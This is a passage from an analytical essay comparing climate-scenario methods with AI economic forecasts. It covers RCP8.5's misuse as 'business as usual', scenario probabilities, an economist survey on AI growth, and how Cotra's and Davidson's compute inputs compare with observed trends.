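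In one case, AI resembles earlier information technology, and in the other it resembles an industrial revolution. Both cases keep today's weak climate policy, with a carbon price of about $6 a tonne in 2020 that rises by 2.5% a year.

| In 2100 | No AI | AI like earlier IT | AI like an industrial revolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in output per person | 1.8% | 2.1% | 4.1% |
| Emissions, billion tonnes of CO₂ a year | 61.8 | 76.2 | 111.1 |
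| Extra warming from AI | – | 0.1°C | 0.8°C |
| Share of AI's economic gains lost to climate costs | – | About a fifth | About a quarter |

In the milder case, the larger economy adds 12.8 billion tonnes of emissions a year and AI computing adds 9.9 billion, which implies that using AI elsewhere saves about 8 billion. In the industrial-revolution case, computing adds 40.4 billion tonnes, nearly twice as much as the larger economy does. To cancel out its own effect, AI would have to cut emissions per dollar across the economy by about 28% in the milder case and 90% in the other.

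An optimal carbon tax substantially reduces the climate costs, to 3.6% of AI's economic gains in the milder case and 1.1% in the other. It also raises investment in AI, because that investment earns a better return in a less damaged economy.

The largest estimates have the least evidence behind them. Ye and colleagues found little direct evidence on transformative AI, so they chose settings that reproduce the growth of past industrial revolutions. The 4.1% is therefore effectively an input. They ran 2,000 simulations that varied AI's emissions and its help with adaptation, but their range doesn't cover uncertainty about growth, which matters more than either. They also don't model energy as a separate sector, so a shortage of grid connections can't slow AI down in their model.

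They also hold climate policy fixed while the economy changes around it. A world with output per person growing at 4.1% could afford far more climate policy than today's, and its government might well choose to adopt it. Even without that, this world is 4.2°C warmer than preindustrial times in 2100, less than the 5°C that SSP5 reaches without climate policy. Researchers who study only the physical climate may therefore have already covered the extra warming by running SSP5, but those who study jobs or inequality won't have covered the effects of AI.

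Carlsen, Nykvist and colleagues (2024) argue in *Chasing artificial intelligence in shared socioeconomic pathways* that AI, which the SSPs leave out, could affect every driver in them and quickly make today's scenarios obsolete. They suggest AI might also help researchers build better scenarios.

Growth in the industrial-revolution case is 4.1% in 2100, far below the 30% in Cotra's definition of transformative AI. In the model, higher output funds more AI, which raises productivity and output again, but the technology inside the AI sector improves at a pace set in advance. AI doesn't speed up AI research, so the model leaves out the feedback loop that matters most in Davidson's simulations.

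### Where the comparison is weakest

Climate damage builds up slowly because each year's emissions add only a little to the carbon dioxide already in the air, and the oceans delay the warming. Of the 3°C that a doubling of carbon dioxide eventually causes in DICE, about 1.7°C arrives within a decade or so, and most of the rest takes centuries. An economist who holds GDP fixed for twenty years of climate research therefore makes only a small mistake and has time to correct it.

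Climate damage also reduces the output that causes emissions, but this feedback is weak. If the world had always produced and emitted 10% more, 3°C of warming would become about 3.3°C, because warming rises roughly in proportion to total emissions. In DICE, the loss would then rise from 3.1% to 3.8% of output. The extra 10% of output therefore causes damage that lowers output by about 0.7%, which is a feedback strength of −0.07 in the formula 1/(1 − *a*). This shrinks the original gain by about 6%. With the most pessimistic damage function that Barrage and Nordhaus test, in which 3°C of warming lowers output by 9%, the feedback shrinks the gain by about 16%.

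Feedback in AI research has the opposite sign and may be much stronger. Davidson roughly estimates its strength at 0.625 if experiments hold research back and 1.25 if they don't. At 0.625, algorithms would improve 2.7 times as fast as they would without the feedback. At 1.25, progress would keep accelerating until something outside the loop stopped it. Nobody has observed this loop at full strength, and an error in the estimate matters far more near 1 than near zero. Moving from −0.07 to −0.17 changes the final result by about 9%, while an equally large move from 0.85 to 0.95 triples it.

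The speed could differ just as much. If the world economy grew 30% a year, output would rise 3.7-fold within one of DICE's five-year steps. NGFS will have taken about two years to replace a damage function that turned out to be unsound, and in Davidson's median simulation, world growth rises from 8.6% to 33% a year in three years.

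## Should scenarios be given probabilities, and what should they be conditional on?

A town deciding how high to build a sea wall needs to know how likely each amount of warming is. Climate researchers have published scenarios for decades but have usually declined to assign probabilities to them. Governments and international organisations now publish AI scenarios, also usually without probabilities.

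### The dispute of 2001

The IPCC's Special Report on Emissions Scenarios (SRES, 2000) gave its scenarios no probabilities and called the main groups "equally sound". The IPCC then combined the scenarios with several climate models and projected warming of 1.4°C to 5.8°C between 1990 and 2100.

Stephen Schneider, a Stanford climatologist, objected to leaving scenarios without probabilities in *What is "dangerous" climate change?* (2001). He argued that policymakers have to weigh how likely a harm is as well as how bad it would be, so if experts don't estimate the odds, users who know less will make up their own. He expected many of these users to treat every temperature in the IPCC's range as equally likely.

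Spreading the odds evenly across a range of projected warming would be wrong even if every scenario were equally likely. Suppose three emissions paths would warm a climate of average sensitivity by 2°C, 3°C and 4°C, and the real climate is 0.7, 1 or 1.4 times as sensitive as average. The nine combinations run from 1.4°C to 5.6°C. If all nine are equally likely, the chance of exceeding 4.5°C is 11%, because only one combination does. Spreading the odds evenly across the range would put that chance at 26%.

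In *Interpretation of high projections for global-mean warming* (2001), the climate researchers Tom Wigley and Sarah Raper treated the SRES scenarios as equally likely and estimated a 90% chance of warming between 1.7°C and 4.9°C. But equal weights favour the families with more scenarios. Modelling teams had written 17 scenarios in the A1 family and only six in A2, so counting all 40 equally makes A1 almost three times as likely as A2.

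Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had worked on SRES, replied to Schneider in *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate* (2001). They argued that natural scientists get probabilities from repeated experiments, but nobody can rerun a society. Emissions depend on choices that people haven't made yet, and population, income and technology all affect one another. They feared that experts' guesses would look precise and hide how little anyone knows.

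The argument about repeated experiments is the weaker part of their reply. Nobody can rerun the 21st-century climate either, and good forecasters routinely give useful odds on single events that depend on human choices, such as elections. Their point about choice is harder to answer, but how much it matters depends on who is using the scenarios. The town with the sea wall controls almost none of the world's emissions, so it has to treat other people's choices as uncertain and needs odds on them. A large government negotiating an emissions treaty is partly choosing between the scenarios, so odds that already include a guess about its own decision would be little use to it.

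A forecaster can make forecasts conditional on the reader's choices and give probabilities for everything else. For example, a minister considering a tax on AI chips needs to know the chance of transformative AI by 2040 with the tax and without it, not an average weighted by how likely she is to introduce it.

### How RCP8.5 became "business as usual"

The Representative Concentration Pathways (RCPs) also came without probabilities. Many readers took the highest, RCP8.5, to be "business as usual", the future to expect if governments did nothing more about climate change. Its developers had called it a scenario of comparatively high emissions, at about the 90th percentile of the no-policy scenarios published by then.

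The misreading is easy to understand. RCP8.5 was the only one of the four pathways whose underlying scenario had no climate policy, so researchers who wanted to compare worlds with and without policy had to use it as the case without. Climate modellers also ran RCP4.5 and RCP8.5 as their core simulations, so researchers studying harvests or flooding had the most data for those two. And because RCP8.5 had the most warming, the effects of warming were easiest to tell from ordinary variation in the weather.

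Justin Ritchie and Hadi Dowlatabadi, in *Why do climate change scenarios return to coal?* (2017), traced the high emissions to an assumption about mining. Modellers had assumed that as oil and gas ran short, miners would learn to extract more and more of the world's coal at an affordable price, but nobody had tested this. Ritchie and Dowlatabadi considered futures with that much coal exceptionally unlikely. Energy modellers, who were generous about learning in coal mining, underestimated it in solar manufacturing.

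In *Emissions – the "business as usual" story is misleading* (2020), Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters estimated that current policies would lead to around 3°C of warming by 2100, and they asked researchers to label RCP8.5 as an unlikely worst case.

Christopher Schwalm, Spencer Glendon and Philip Duffy defended the high-emissions scenario RCP8.5 in their 2020 paper *RCP8.5 tracks cumulative CO2 emissions*. They found that total CO2 emissions since 2005 had matched the scenario to within 1%, and calculated that it would also be the closest match up to mid-century under stated policies. Hausfather and Peters replied that the match relied on uncertain estimates of emissions from land use.

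A close match in cumulative emissions is weak evidence about where emissions are heading. Suppose emissions start at 40 billion tonnes a year and grow by 2% a year for 15 years. On a second path, they grow at the same rate for ten years and then stay flat. The two totals differ by only 2%, although the paths lead to very different outcomes in 2100. Schwalm and colleagues had a stronger argument when they defended RCP8.5 as a tool for studying risks up to 2050, since warming depends mainly on the total emitted so far.

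*The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)* (Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026) sets out the scenarios for the next round of coordinated climate simulations, which will inform the IPCC's seventh assessment. The paper calls the emissions in SSP5-8.5, the successor to RCP8.5, implausible because of the cost of renewables, new climate policies and recent emission trends. Many of the lowest earlier emission paths no longer fit recent trends either. The new scenarios range from a High one, in which climate policy fails, through a medium one that follows current policy, to low ones in line with international agreements.

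Van Vuuren and colleagues still give no probabilities. They think the probabilistic emissions forecasts that other researchers have published depend on subjective choices that the field doesn't share. They do require every scenario to be plausible, meaning that its likelihood is not negligible, and they want the High scenario to be "as high as plausible". They expect the highest and lowest scenarios to be less likely than those in between, which gives readers a rough ranking, more than SRES offered.

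The judgement of what is plausible is conditional, because all the new scenarios leave out the effects of climate change on the economy. Van Vuuren and colleagues acknowledge that this matters most for the High scenario, where those effects would be largest. Most of the climate models will now calculate how much carbon dioxide forests and oceans absorb as the planet warms, instead of taking the concentration as given. This includes a natural feedback but still leaves out the economic one. Woodard and colleagues estimated that the two nearly cancel in a high-forcing world, so concentrations in the High scenario could come out somewhat too high.

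Even if a scenario's emissions are implausibly high, lower emissions could still cause very high warming if forests and oceans absorb less carbon, or the climate is more sensitive, than expected. A scenario's probability therefore depends on whether the reader means its emissions or its temperature.

### Asking economists for the odds

The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament that Hadshar compared with Cotra's inputs, attached probabilities to AI scenarios, as Schneider had wanted for climate scenarios. Between October 2025 and February 2026 it surveyed 69 economists, 52 people from AI companies and policy institutes, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the US public. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports the results.

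Respondents read three scenarios describing what AI might be able to do by the end of 2030. An ability counted only if AI could do the task about as cheaply and reliably as a human professional. Respondents then estimated the chance that a panel of experts at the end of 2030 would pick each scenario as the best match for AI's actual abilities, and forecast the US economy both overall and under each scenario.

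| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freelance software work | About half of the jobs that take a person eight hours | Almost all jobs of up to five days | No human freelancer does better |
| Research | Literature reviews as good as a capable PhD student's | Automated labs make rapid but incremental advances | Years of work takes days, weeks or months |
| Household robots | Load a dishwasher in some homes, slowly | Do so in any US home, as fast as most people | Do so in any home in the world, faster than most people |
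| Economists' average probability | 38.6% | 47.4% | 14.0% |
| Economists' median growth forecast, 2025–29 | 2.0% a year | 2.6% a year | 3.3% a year |

The median economist expects 2.5% growth overall, both for 2025–29 and for 2045–49. In the rapid scenario, the median economist forecasts 3.5% for 2045–49, and the AI company and policy respondents forecast 5.3%. Every group's forecast is far below the 30% in Cotra's definition of transformative AI, even assuming that AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks.

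The economists' main reason was that they expected AI to be adopted slowly, as electricity and personal computers were. Some also doubted that a developed economy could sustain double-digit growth, which has no precedent, according to *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study. Karger and colleagues suggest another explanation. The survey page displayed past growth prominently, and people may have stayed too close to it.

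The sample is another reason for caution, since the final results include 121 of the 4,866 experts contacted. The economists who answered were younger and more often European than those invited, so the researchers gave more weight to the under-represented groups. This lowered the rapid-scenario forecast for 2045–49 from 4.0% to 3.5%.

The dates also don't match, because the scenarios describe AI at the end of 2030 and the nearer growth forecast stops at the beginning of that year. The 3.3% therefore covers only years before rapid-scenario AI arrives.

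### The weighted-average rule

An overall forecast has to equal the weighted average of the conditional ones. For 2025–29 the economists' answers give 0.386 × 2.0 + 0.474 × 2.6 + 0.14 × 3.3 = 2.47%, which rounds to their overall forecast of 2.5%. For 2045–49, the rule shows what they must expect if AI progress is not rapid:

2.5% = 0.14 × 3.5% + 0.86 × g, so g ≈ 2.3%

It is easy to combine forecasts from different groups by mistake. The paper's abstract gives growth of around 4% in the rapid scenario, which matches the median forecast for 2045–49 from economists and AI specialists taken together. Their overall forecast is 2.9%, so if they also gave the scenario a 14% chance, they would expect 2.7% growth otherwise. Combining the 4% with the economists' overall forecast of 2.5% would put growth outside the rapid scenario at 2.3%, which looks reasonable but mixes two groups' opinions.

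The rule holds exactly for averages, but the survey reports medians, and with AI the two could be very different. Suppose a forecaster sees an 86% chance of 2% growth and a 14% chance of 30% growth. Her median is 2%, but her average is 5.9%. A median forecast of ordinary growth can therefore hide a substantial chance of transformative AI. Anyone using the forecast to plan a pension system would want to see both the median and the average.

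Averaging probabilities and growth forecasts separately across people causes a similar problem. If one economist gives rapid progress a 30% chance and expects 10% growth from it, rapid progress contributes 3 points to her overall forecast. If another gives it no chance, it contributes nothing to his, whatever growth he would expect from it. The average contribution is 1.5 points. But if he would have expected 3% growth, multiplying the average probability (15%) by the average growth forecast (6.5%) gives only about 1 point.

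Karger and colleagues checked each person's answers against the rule, but very loosely. They queried an overall forecast only if it differed from the weighted average by more than five times the forecast itself, so someone who forecast 2.5% overall could have given answers that implied an average of 14% without being queried. They also applied a stricter check, which required the overall forecast to lie between the lowest and highest conditional ones. They asked people whose answers failed this check to reconsider, and dropped answers that still failed. Neither step changed the results much.

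A forecaster's range for each scenario must also be consistent with her overall range. If she gives rapid progress a 20% chance and her standard deviation for growth in that case is 4 points, that case alone contributes 0.2 × 4² = 3.2 to the variance of her overall forecast. Her overall standard deviation must then be at least 1.8 points. If she states 1.5, her answers are inconsistent whatever she believes about the other scenarios. Between 11% and 21% of the economists' forecasts had this problem, depending on the question, although the curves the researchers fitted to the answers may explain some of these inconsistencies.

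### An ordinary baseline is a forecast of slow AI

The typical medium-run forecast from government agencies and private forecasters is 2.0% growth. The economists expect the same growth if AI progress is slow, a scenario they give a 38.6% chance. By their estimates, someone who predicts rapid AI progress but uses official growth figures is using the growth rate expected under slow progress.

If the economists are right, holding the economy fixed causes only a small error. Annual growth of 3.3% instead of 2.0% would make the economy about 6.5% larger after five years, which would hardly change what a developer can afford.

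On the economists' view, learning the growth rate would tell us little about AI. We can treat their combined forecasts for 2025–29 as bell curves, centred on 3.4% with rapid AI progress and 2.3% without it, with standard deviations of about 2.0 and 1.4 points. Observing 2% growth would then lower the probability that progress had been rapid only from 14% to about 8%, and observing 5% growth would raise it to about 37%. But in Davidson's simulations, 2% growth would nearly rule out AI that was close to doing all cognitive work. How much a fixed baseline matters therefore depends heavily on whether the economists or the simulations are closer to the truth.

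### Do forecasters disagree about AI or about economics?

Cunningham, who collected 14 published forecasts, concluded that their authors disagree mainly about how far AI will improve. Karger and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion. They imagine picking an economist and a scenario at random and drawing a growth rate from that economist's forecast. They then split the variance of the result for 2025–29 into four parts:

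| Source of variance | Share |
|---|---|
| Each economist's uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7% |
| Each economist's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% |
| Disagreement between economists about growth within a scenario | 16.1% |
| Disagreement between economists about which scenario will happen | 0.3% |

Most of the variance is plain uncertainty. Of the part that comes from disagreement, about 98% concerns what AI would do to the economy.

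Karger and colleagues acknowledge that two people can picture different AI under the same scenario label. Each scenario bundles software, research and robots, and someone who expects brilliant software and clumsy robots has to choose one anyway. Some of the disagreement they count as economic could therefore be about AI. They think the effect is limited, because people who departed from the descriptions mostly did so in the same direction, toward faster software and slower robots.

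The split also depends on how much the economists think AI would affect growth. The economist at the lower quartile gives rapid progress a 6.7% chance, and the one at the upper quartile gives it 20%. If both think rapid progress would add one percentage point to growth, this disagreement makes their overall forecasts differ by only 0.13 points. If both think it would add 20 points, as some models of full automation imply, their forecasts differ by 2.7 points.

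Cunningham and Karger's team may therefore both be right about the people they studied. Two models of full automation in Cunningham's collection have far higher growth than the rest, so assumptions about AI matter a great deal there. Most economists in the survey don't believe that even very capable AI would raise growth that much. Evidence on how quickly firms adopt AI would help more to settle the disagreement in the survey than another forecast of AI's abilities.

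### Two official sets of AI scenarios

The UK and the OECD have both published scenarios for AI in 2030 without giving them probabilities. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) presents five scenarios, from "Slow Burn" to "Take-Off", and scores each from 1 to 5 on capability, access to models, security, adoption, job losses and global cooperation. The OECD's *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) describes four paths, in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates, and scores AI on nine abilities such as language, creativity and physical manipulation.

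| | Forecasting Research Institute survey | UK scenarios | OECD scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI capability | Three levels | Three levels across five stories | Four levels, scored on nine abilities |
| Growth | Respondents forecast a number for each level | In words, such as "minimal" or like the post-war boom | Not fixed |
| Employment | Respondents forecast numbers | In words, such as "recession-era" unemployment | Not fixed |
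| Chip prices and interest rates | Not asked | Not fixed | Not fixed |
| Policy | Whatever respondents expect | No UK intervention; other countries act | An uncertainty, not a fixed path |
| Probabilities | Yes | Outside its scope | Not assigned |

The UK scenarios describe plenty of feedback between AI and the economy, but only in prose, so a reader can follow the logic without being able to check whether the amounts add up. In "Slow Burn", a fall in AI company valuations in 2028 tightens credit and briefly slows growth, and developers turn from new research to selling what they have. In "Transformation Economy", AI puts so many people out of work that lower consumer spending almost cancels the productivity gains. Even in "Take-Off", where AI beats experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, growth resembles that of the post-war boom. US growth averaged about 4% a year between 1951 and 1973,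 which is much closer to the surveyed economists' figures than to GATE's or Davidson's.

The UK scenarios leave out UK policy, just as climate scenarios leave out climate policy, so that officials can test their own plans against each scenario. Officials would also benefit from probabilities for everything they don't control, such as US policy or the pace of AI research.

The UK stories can't simply be given probabilities, however, because the Government Office for Science says they are not mutually exclusive and that the real future will mix several of them. Probabilities add up to 100% only if exactly one of the outcomes happens. The survey avoided this problem by asking which description a panel would choose as the best match. Counting each story as one-fifth likely would also be wrong because the stories were chosen for variety. For the first edition, the writers started with 32 combinations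 of extremes, discarded the incoherent ones, and had experts vote for the five most diverse and informative of the remaining 13. The number of stories of a given kind therefore has no bearing on how likely that kind of future is.

The OECD's paths would be easier to assign probabilities to, because they differ mainly in how fast AI improves. Hobbs and colleagues judged the evidence too weak to rule out any of them. But when they asked experts what they expected by 2030, the answers fell around the "slows" and "continues" paths, which gives a rough ranking.

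For the accelerating path, Hobbs and colleagues assume that the length of task AI can complete keeps doubling and that each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first takes seven months, endlessly many doublings take 7 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 70 months, so the length becomes infinite in just under six years. They stop at 2030 and report only "more than a month" for most kinds of task. They assume the speed-up and do not calculate it from how much AI would help AI research or who would pay. They discuss both, noting that disappointing productivity could reduce investment and strong productivity could increase it, but these effects don't change the path.

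AI scenarios also go out of date faster than climate ones. The OECD analysis uses evidence up to October 2025, and its scenario in which progress stalls keeps AI near that level until 2030. The Government Office for Science reports that the length of software task that leading models complete about half the time rose from roughly four minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, doubling about every three months. Even in the office's slowest scenarios, AI in 2030 is much more capable than AI in 2026. "Slow progress" therefore means something different in each publication, and a probability given to one publication's slow-progress scenario can't be applied to another's.

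### Forecasts that change what they forecast

Economic forecasts, unlike weather forecasts, can affect what they predict. If a respected forecaster predicts transformative AI by 2035, investors may build more data centres and bring it closer. A government may also restrict training runs and delay it.

Something like this may have happened to RCP8.5. Van Vuuren and colleagues call its emissions implausible partly because of climate policy, and warnings about a very hot future presumably helped persuade governments to adopt that policy. Nobody knows how much the warnings contributed, and the coal assumptions would have been doubtful anyway. But a frightening scenario that never happens may still have been useful because people believed it.

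Many economists in the survey also thought rapid AI progress would make large programmes such as a universal basic income more likely, though some thought action unlikely for now because AI hadn't caused enough disruption. The economists' median estimate was a 15% chance that the US would adopt something like a "Manhattan Project for AI" by the end of 2026, costing 0.4% of GDP a year. They expected it to add 0.2 percentage points to growth. Such a project would also speed up AI progress, so the policy response could strengthen the trend that prompted it.

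Publishing a forecast that allows for its own effect is possible in principle. The economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed this in *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954). The forecaster has to find a number that will still be right after people have reacted to it. Suppose the chance of transformative AI by 2035 would be 20% if nobody published anything, and that every 10 points of published probability attract enough investment to add 2 points. If *p* is the published figure, then

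p = 20% + 0.2p, so p = 25%

This is the same arithmetic as the feedback between AI and output, with a strength of 0.2. Now suppose the chance would be 40% if no forecast were published, and that every 10 points of published probability lead governments to impose restrictions that lower the chance by 6 points. Then p = 40% − 0.6p, which also gives 25%. Two forecasters could therefore publish the same number while believing very different things about the technology. A government that read 25% and dropped its restrictions would be safe in the investment case but badly mistaken in the regulation case, where the restrictions were keeping the chance below 40%.

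Sometimes more than one forecast would prove correct if published. Imagine that investors will pay for the next generation of data centres only if the published chance is above 30%. With the data centres the chance is 45%, and without them it is 15%. A forecaster could publish either number and be right. Both numbers depend on investment as well as the technology, and her choice between them partly decides what happens. She could instead publish two conditional forecasts, 45% if investors build and 15% if they don't, which remain correct whatever the investors do.

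## How can a conditional forecast be checked against what happened?

If investors build only half of the new data centres, neither of the forecaster's two conditional numbers, 45% and 15%, applies, and her forecast is hard to judge. Climate researchers always face this problem, because the world never exactly follows the path of greenhouse gases that a warming projection assumes. They have found a way to deal with it, part of which also works for AI forecasts.

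### Testing the physics apart from the emissions

A projection of warming can miss because the climate model is wrong, or because people emitted more or less than the modeller assumed. Hausfather, Drake and colleagues (2020) separated the two kinds of error in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*. They compared 17 projections published between 1970 and 2001 with observations up to 2017, or up to the year the projection ended.

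The first test compared projected and observed warming over time. A projection passed if the gap between the two was small enough to be due to chance, given the uncertainty in both. Ten of the 17 projections passed. Four projected too much warming and three too little.

Then they compared the warming per unit of radiative forcing:

warming for doubled CO₂ = 3.7 × (rise in temperature ÷ rise in forcing)

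The formula divides warming by the change in forcing, then multiplies by 3.7, the forcing from doubled carbon dioxide, to put every projection on the same scale. In an invented example, a modeller projects 0.6°C of warming from a 1.5-watt rise in forcing, and the world then warms by 0.44°C from a 1.1-watt rise. The projected warming is more than a third too high, but the formula gives 1.48°C in both cases. The model was right about how the climate responds, so the error came from the modeller's emissions assumptions. Of the 17 projections, 14 passed this comparison.

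The best-known case is the projection that James Hansen of NASA presented to the US Senate in 1988. It had three scenarios: A with fast-growing emissions, C with drastic cuts, and B in between, which he thought perhaps the most plausible. Scenario B projected about 54% more warming than has occurred since. But its forcing rose 27% faster than the actual forcing, mainly because Hansen expected more methane and halocarbons (industrial gases, some of which damage the ozone layer). Dividing 1.54 by 1.27 leaves about 21% too much warming per unit of forcing. Roughly a third of that excess arises because the models' air temperatures are compared with a historical record that uses water temperatures at sea, which have risen more slowly, and the rest is within the uncertainty.

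Hausfather and colleagues also scored each projection. A score of 1 means a perfect match, and 0 means the projection did no better than assuming no change.

| Projection | Assumed forcing, compared with actual | Score for warming over time | Score for warming per unit of forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hansen 1988, scenario A | Rose 97% faster | 0.38 | 0.81 |
| Hansen 1988, scenario B | Rose 27% faster | 0.48 | 0.79 |
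| Hansen 1988, scenario C | Roughly constant after 2000 | 0.66 | 0.28 |
| IPCC 1990 | Rose 55% faster | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Mitchell 1970 | At the low end of estimates | 0.91 | 0.41 |

Hansen used the same model for all three scenarios, so their scores in the last column ought to be similar. Scenario C's score differs because the formula assumes that temperature keeps pace with forcing. When forcing levels off, the oceans keep warming for decades, and the warming per unit of forcing looks too high. The adjustment therefore works only if the real path was roughly like the assumed one.

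J. M. Mitchell's 1970 projection has the second-highest score for warming over time, but it fails the comparison per unit of forcing. Like several models of the 1970s, it left out the heat that the oceans absorb, which made the projected warming too fast, and every greenhouse gas except carbon dioxide, which made it too slow. These errors cancelled out in the comparison over time. The climate scientists' blog RealClimate (2019) concluded from the study that current models are probably getting things right "for mostly the right reasons". Temperatures alone could not have supported that conclusion, because Mitchell's projection matched them too.

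A projection can pass more easily when the record of observations is short. The IPCC's 2001 projection counts as a pass even though its score, per unit of forcing, could be anywhere from −0.13 to 0.98. Hausfather and colleagues left the IPCC's 2007 projection out of their main count because its record was short.

### The economic half of a climate projection

Hausfather and colleagues set aside errors in emissions. *IPCC baseline scenarios have over-projected CO2 emissions and economic growth* (Burgess, Ritchie and colleagues, 2020) examines those errors. It compares what happened between 2005 and 2017 with two sets of scenarios that assume no new climate policy, one from the IPCC's 2014 assessment and one from the SSPs. Emissions from energy grew more slowly than in 83% of the older scenarios and 73% of the SSP ones.

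The real world had some climate policy, so a mismatch with actual emissions doesn't by itself make a scenario without climate policy wrong. Burgess and colleagues therefore split emissions into the same four factors as Woodard and colleagues: population, GDP per person, energy per dollar of GDP and CO₂ per unit of energy. Climate policy should mostly affect the last two. But the scenarios had energy per dollar about right for the world as a whole, CO₂ per unit of energy only slightly too high, and population nearly right. The main error was in GDP per person, which grew too fast in every region in all the SSP baselines, and in every region except Asia in most of the older ones.

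The financial crisis explains nearly all of the error in rich countries, where the error almost disappears if 2008 and 2009 are excluded, but not in much of the developing world. Growth there fell short by roughly one to three percentage points a year, and Burgess and colleagues point to events such as the Arab Spring, the Syrian civil war and Venezuela's inflation. Economic forecasters also tend to be too optimistic, partly because recessions lower growth more than booms raise it and forecasters seldom predict recessions.

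A shortfall like this is hard to make up quickly. If a region grows one percentage point a year more slowly than its baseline from 2005 to 2020, it has to grow 0.75 points a year faster than the baseline to catch up by 2040, but only 0.19 points faster to catch up by 2100. Burgess and colleagues thought it unlikely that incomes would catch up by 2040 but possible by 2100. Twelve years that include a severe recession are a small sample, and economists disagree widely about growth over the rest of the century.

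The SSPs' forecasts of ordinary economic growth were already too high by 2017, and the missing feedback from climate damage doesn't seem to have caused the error. Burgess and colleagues attribute the gap to other causes, and cite climate damage as a reason to doubt that growth will catch up later.

Forecasts of AI's economic impact are exposed to the same kind of error. If US growth in 2030 is one percentage point above an old baseline, someone will credit AI with the difference, even though the baseline itself could be wrong by that much. An error of one point a year is about fourteen times the contribution Acemoglu expects from AI, so growth above a baseline is weak evidence about AI unless the effect is large.

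### How Cotra's and Davidson's inputs compare with the record

Cotra's and Davidson's forecasts also combine two estimates, how much effective compute developers will have and how much AI needs. Nobody can check the forecast dates yet, so people who now call Cotra's 2050 too late are comparing it with newer forecasts.

Researchers can mark the inputs, though. Effective compute is a product, so, as Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy points out, the growth rates of its parts add up, and each part can be checked separately. John Crox did this for Davidson's model in 2025, using Epoch AI's data on what developers had actually built. In February 2026 Scott Alexander drew on Crox's work in his review for Astral Codex Ten, which covers Cotra's inputs as well. By Alexander's figures, each quantity grew every year by these multiples:

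| | Forecast | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 2.8 | 3.6 |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 1.3 | 3.0 |
| Effective compute | 3.6 | 10.7 |

(The 2.8 follows from the other two forecast figures.) Alexander judged that Cotra and Davidson came close on both spending and the price of compute. They did not allow for longer training runs, which also add to training compute.

Over five years, these rates put effective compute about 230 times higher than forecast, or 2.4 orders of magnitude. Algorithms account for 1.8 of those and training compute for the other 0.6. An error of one percentage point a year in forecast world growth would have added only 0.02 orders of magnitude.

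Crox's own comparison has a wider gap, with effective compute growing about 12-fold a year against 2.5-fold in Davidson's original settings. In both comparisons, most of the error comes from algorithms.

This was the input Cotra had researched least. The compute needed to match her benchmark, an image classifier called AlexNet, had fallen by a factor of about 1.7 a year, but she assumed a factor of about 1.3 in her forecast. Using 1.7 would have removed only about a third of the error. The rest came from the benchmark. Alexander explains that researchers had already found most of the possible reductions in compute for an easy task like matching AlexNet, but still had plenty of room to improve on the hardest tasks.

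Cotra added by hand the assumption that investors would respond to better AI, so her success on spending is not evidence for holding the economy fixed. The superforecasters in Hadshar's comparison did much worse, forecasting $35 million for the largest training run of 2024. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which came out two months after that year ended, cost roughly $400 million. Judged by this one model, Cotra's forecast of $1 billion for 2025 was about 2.5 times too high, and the superforecasters' figure was too low by a factor of about 11.

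### Does the corrected model give 2030?

Alexander reports that Davidson's model gives a date of 2030 for AGI, meaning AI that can do all the work people do, once Crox puts in the observed numbers. This summarizes Crox's result correctly, but the observed numbers account for only about half of the change in the forecast.

Crox replaced the model's growth rates for compute and algorithms with Epoch AI's, which alone moved its date from about 2040 to late 2034. He also cut the effective compute needed for full automation from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² FLOP, which alone moved the date to 2032. To get the lower figure, he estimated that AI systems of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks, then used Davidson's compute gap to work out how far they were from full automation. The two changes together give late 2028. The average of Crox's central, aggressive and conservative scenarios, which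 run from 2026 to 2035, is roughly 2030.

Updating the growth rates is like replacing Hansen's forcing with the actual forcing. Lowering the compute requirement is like changing how strongly the climate responds, and the evidence for it is much weaker. Crox admits that the 2.5% is hard to ground in data, though he found that the date doesn't depend heavily on it.

Progress so far gives a little evidence about how much compute AI needs. By early 2026, AI systems could do most tasks that take a person a few seconds and many that take an hour, but they were not transformative. Alexander takes this to rule out the version of Cotra's calculation in which a horizon of seconds is enough for transformative AI. He also thinks a horizon of years is probably unnecessary. Dropping both, along with the genome, lifetime and evolution anchors, barely changes the forecast, because the high and low estimates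 cancel. Alexander concedes that this may have been luck, and Mitchell's projection shows that errors that cancel in one period may not cancel in the next.

### Is effective compute a fair yardstick?

Climate scientists estimate forcing from gas concentrations and the physics of radiation, so they don't need temperature records to know it. AI researchers have no such independent measure of algorithmic efficiency. They infer it from how much compute a newer model needs to match an older one's performance. If AI improves faster than expected, they will record more algorithmic progress, and AI's ability per unit of effective compute may still match the forecast, so testing that ratio is partly circular. Raw training compute doesn't have this problem, but it leaves out algorithmic progress, which caused most of the error.

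The threefold rate is also uncertain. It comes from models from 2012 to 2023 and mainly covers pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from a large body of text. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* covers models from 2023 to 2025, includes the later stages of training, and finds that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability fell by a factor of 16 to 60 a year. This measures how quickly developers can match an existing model. That is probably easier than reaching a new level of ability, so the threefold rate may be the better comparison for a forecast of AI that nobody has built.

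Researchers also don't know exactly where the gains come from. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* reviews the improvements individually and cites tests of five common design changes, including a better way to encode word order. Together, these changes reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of 1.5, which is about four months of progress at the threefold yearly rate. Without knowing what drove past progress, forecasters have little basis for predicting when it will slow.

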